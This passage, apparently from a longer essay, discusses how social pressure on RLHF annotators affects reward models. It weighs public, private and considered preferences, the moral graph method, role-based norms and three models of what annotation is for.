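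One way to tell whether an annotator values a norm or follows it only under pressure is to see what she does when she can escape the pressure. If she switches to an unsupervised batch at the same pay, she probably dislikes being supervised. If she still follows the norm when nobody is watching, she may value it, although she may also just be used to it.

Even a pressure that an annotator welcomes may be irrelevant to the user. She may enjoy getting on well with colleagues who like the business plan, but her friendships don't help the person who wrote it. A norm against humiliating people, however, also protects the user.

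Suppose again that colleagues add 0.7 to the pressure to choose praise, and the annotator's belief that criticism is unkind adds 0.5. A developer who wants to preserve the annotator's values would subtract only the 0.7, and the reward model would score praise and criticism equally. This respects her norm but leaves the user no better informed about the flaw. On reflection, she might decide that kindness doesn't require letting someone invest in a bad plan.

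### A private prejudice

The case for learning private preferences is weakest when they are worse than the public ones. Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a question about whom to hire, one that relies on an ethnic stereotype and one that compares the candidates' records. She privately favours the stereotyped answer by 0.8 in log-odds, but the disapproval she expects lowers the log-odds of her choosing it by 2.0. The last column of the table assumes that the model gave each answer half the time before training.

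| What the reward model learns | Log-odds of the stereotype | Chance of choosing it | Model's use of it after training, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her report | −1.2 | 23.1% | 2.7% |
| Her private preference | +0.8 | 69.0% | 91.7% |

The correction that makes a model more candid about business plans would make it prejudiced about hiring. The numbers are invented, and the pressure is much larger than the average bias Blair and colleagues found in surveys on racial prejudice.

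Having to argue in public may change people's views as well as hide their prejudices. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) contrasts politics as a market, where people bring fixed interests to a secret vote, with politics as a forum, where they argue in public and may change their minds. In a public argument, saying that a policy suits you persuades nobody, so you have to offer reasons that others could accept. Elster argues that people who keep doing this may come to hold views they at first only pretended to hold. He later called a related effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of public deliberation starts from that idea. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill defended open voting, arguing that voters should be answerable for their votes because those votes affect other people.

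On this view, the annotator's public choice of the fair answer may be the better guide, even if she doesn't yet mean it. But Elster also recognises limits to public debate, including conformity and special interests that present themselves as the general interest. Annotation has the further weakness that a supervisor can see which response an annotator clicked without asking her to justify it. The annotator then faces the pressure of an audience without having to find good reasons for her choice.

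In a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), the economist John Harsanyi argued that morality should try to satisfy people's preferences but give no weight to antisocial ones such as sadism, envy and malice. Goodwill towards a person is a reason to help him get what he wants, but not to help him hurt someone else. A developer who followed Harsanyi would recover people's private preferences and then openly remove the prejudiced ones, instead of counting on embarrassment to hide them.

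Somebody then has to decide which preferences to exclude. Harsanyi's theory also excludes choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath (1988) argues in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* that this makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The worry applies to AI developers too, since a company that can discard preferences it considers antisocial can also discard ones it finds inconvenient.

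Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification, which Elster discusses in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (1996), is a reason to distrust the preferences people state in public. Kuran argues that policies most people dislike can survive because each person overestimates how many others support them and rarely hears the arguments against them. A widely used model trained on publicly stated preferences could make this worse by repeating the approved opinion to millions of people.

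Kuran is mainly concerned with people who hide reasonable objections, while the case for publicity concerns people who hide selfish or cruel ones. A dataset of clicks doesn't show which kind an annotator is hiding. A developer who knew exactly how strong the pressure was would still have to judge whether it suppressed a sound opinion or a prejudice.

### Tests that reward the approved answer

Some tests of reward models take the socially approved answer as correct. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tests 27 models and examines five strong reward models in detail. In one test, the correct answer is the action that follows a social norm that the prompt doesn't state. The five models chose it 88–95% of the time. In another, the preferred answer goes against a stereotype. Leading models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but to favour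 ones about gender and occupation.

If annotators hide their prejudices, a reward model that learned their private preferences would do worse on these tests than one that learned the preferences they express publicly. A developer who corrected for social pressure might then undo the correction by choosing the model with the best scores. That could be right for hiring advice but wrong for business plans.

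Rewarding the absence of a stereotype can also mean rewarding an irrelevant response. One of the tests pairs a stereotyped sentence that fits the context with an irrelevant one, and scores the irrelevant one as the better choice. Four of the five models chose the stereotyped sentence in 87–95% of these pairs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez interpret this as a trade-off between avoiding stereotypes and responding to the context.

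### What people would want on reflection

A considered preference is what someone would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully about them. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi similarly distinguishes actual from informed preferences and discusses how the distinction applies to drug addiction.

Considered preferences would resolve some conflicts between public and private ones. An annotator who learned that the user was about to invest her savings might choose the critical response whether or not colleagues were watching. An annotator who believed an ethnic stereotype might abandon it after seeing evidence that it was false, though the same evidence might not sway someone who simply disliked the group.

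A developer could give annotators the facts, let them discuss the case and ask them again later. This costs more than an ordinary comparison, and whoever selects the facts can influence the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that an AI could model how people reason and infer what they would want if they thought harder. This would make Armstrong and Mindermann's problem worse, because the developer would need assumptions about how people ought to reason as well as how they distort their answers.

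Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution, because people's values can change even when they learn nothing new. Someone may take up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or get used to living under oppression. The later preferences needn't be better informed than the earlier ones, so the idea of a considered preference doesn't determine which ones a system should follow. A system that served whatever people currently wanted might also change what they want in undesirable ways.

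### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people what they pay attention to when they choose, instead of which response they prefer. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely a means to something else. Someone looking for a restaurant to catch up with a close friend needs one that is open, but that is only a practical requirement. Wanting a place that suits an intimate conversation reflects a value. By this definition, pleasing a supervisor to keep a job isn't a value, while being kind to the user may be.

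Their method, moral graph elicitation, works as follows:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should answer a difficult question. If the participant offers a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices from their own life and what they paid attention to.
2. The chatbot turns the answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of the things the person looks for. The participant can edit it.
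3. A language model writes stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser.
4. If most agree, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second for that context.

The researchers then rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. It counts indirect support, so if people consider A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the votes for A also count toward D's rank.

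They tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters used on January 6. The median participant took 15 minutes. In the end, 97% of participants had a values card, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% felt well represented, and about 89% thought the graph was fair even if other participants hadn't voted for their value as the wisest.

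Klingefjord and colleagues argue that social pressure has less effect on values collected this way. People learn what to pay attention to by living by a value, so it is hard to claim one convincingly after only hearing a rousing speech. As evidence, they report that participants who began with ideological statements were as likely as others to say their final values expressed what they cared about.

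This shows that participants were satisfied, but it doesn't test resistance to pressure, because the study didn't compare participants who were pressured with participants who weren't. The method may also add pressure. The chatbot drafts people's values, and the prompts for the stories ask for changes that look like gains in wisdom, so an agreeable participant can easily say yes. The researchers acknowledge that bias in the language model could affect the results. They could check the stories by writing equally persuasive ones in which the change is reversed. If participants thought both changes made the person wiser, the arrows would reflect how the stories were told.

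The approach does offer a way to handle the prejudiced annotator. She would have to explain what she looks for in a job candidate, and other people could judge whether it is wiser to consider candidates' records than their ethnicity. Nobody would have to rely on her embarrassment or prepare a list of forbidden preferences.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the ultimate target, whether public, private or considered. They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, and that preferences are useful mainly as evidence of those. They propose that each AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

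They suggest some of these standards for a general-purpose assistant. It should recognise that it may not know what the user wants, and help with hard choices without pretending to know the best option. It should respect the user's values, which can matter more than an immediate request, and avoid manipulating the user. It should respect other people, and may refuse to help the user harm them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already does something like this, although developers describe it as learning preferences. Annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it. The researchers imagine asking users if they would like a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Most might sincerely say yes, but the stories' owners could still have a fair claim to a veto.

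For the business plan, the developer would ask what a good adviser should tell someone in the user's position. An annotator could answer that without considering whether she herself prefers praise or criticism. For the hiring question, a standard of fair treatment would rule out the stereotype even if most annotators privately liked it.

People may never agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, and that groups can run separate systems when the effects on others are small. They hope that people will at least agree on minimum safety standards when the effects are large.

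Social pressure can also distort the negotiation, because people may publicly accept a norm they privately think is unjust. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many existing norms are oppressive, and they call for institutions that allow free and fair agreement. People could debate the norms in public and then vote on them in secret, so that they have to give reasons but can still safely reject the popular view.

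### On whose behalf annotators answer

The right correction also depends on why a developer consults annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to consider. Under the evidence model, they provide information about facts or what a community thinks. Under the authority model, they are a representative group with some right to decide how the system behaves.

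Coyne's distinctions imply different treatments of social pressure.

| Role of the annotators | What a label should record | Effect of wanting to please the company | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would choose | Helpful if annotators guess correctly | Clearer instructions and comparison with the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | What is true | Harmful | Qualified annotators who answer independently, and an estimate of the pressure |
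| Evidence about a community | What its members think | Harmful | A representative sample that answers privately |
| Authority | What the representatives decide | Harmful, because it undermines their independence | Protection before they answer |

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an example of extension. Coyne quotes its developers as saying "we are aligning to our preferences", and notes that they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In such a project, trying to please the company is part of an annotator's job. If annotators wrongly think the company wants bad business plans praised, it should tell them what it does want rather than try to recover their private opinions.

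A developer who uses annotators' answers as evidence about a community has to decide which of the community's opinions to measure. Whether a joke is offensive may depend on both what people are willing to condemn in public and what they laugh at in private. Asking annotators "Would most people here object to this?" measures the public standard even if the annotators don't share it.

The authority model restricts what a developer may do after collecting feedback. Suppose a representative group votes for praise, and the developer subtracts 1.2 to correct for pressure, so that criticism wins. Even if 1.2 is an accurate estimate of the pressure, the developer has overruled the people who were supposed to decide. Repeating the vote by secret ballot would deal with the pressure and leave the decision with the group.

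Coyne argues that developers often combine the models in ways that conflict. A company can't treat annotators as representatives of the public while removing those who disagree with its designers. If it also advertises the result as the public's choice, it appears to share responsibility for the system's behaviour while keeping control. Vague instructions are also a problem. If annotators are told only to judge whether a response is "helpful", some may apply company policy and others their own opinion, and the labels will mix the two.

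He mainly recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing a model for each. He would use evidence for factual accuracy, community evidence for offensiveness, mainly extension for style, and authority for political controversies. The business plan raises at least two of these questions. Whether the plan has a flaw is a matter of fact, while how gently to point it out is largely a matter of style. A single comparison forces the annotator to weigh accuracy against gentleness, and social pressure affects how she weighs them. If the company asked about them separately, she could say that the praise is kinder and also that it is wrong.

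Asking separate questions about kindness and accuracy doesn't determine how much weight each should get in the final reward. Coyne notes that any method has to set such weights, and that developers must again decide whether to base them on the designers' judgment, the evidence or the views of representatives of the public.
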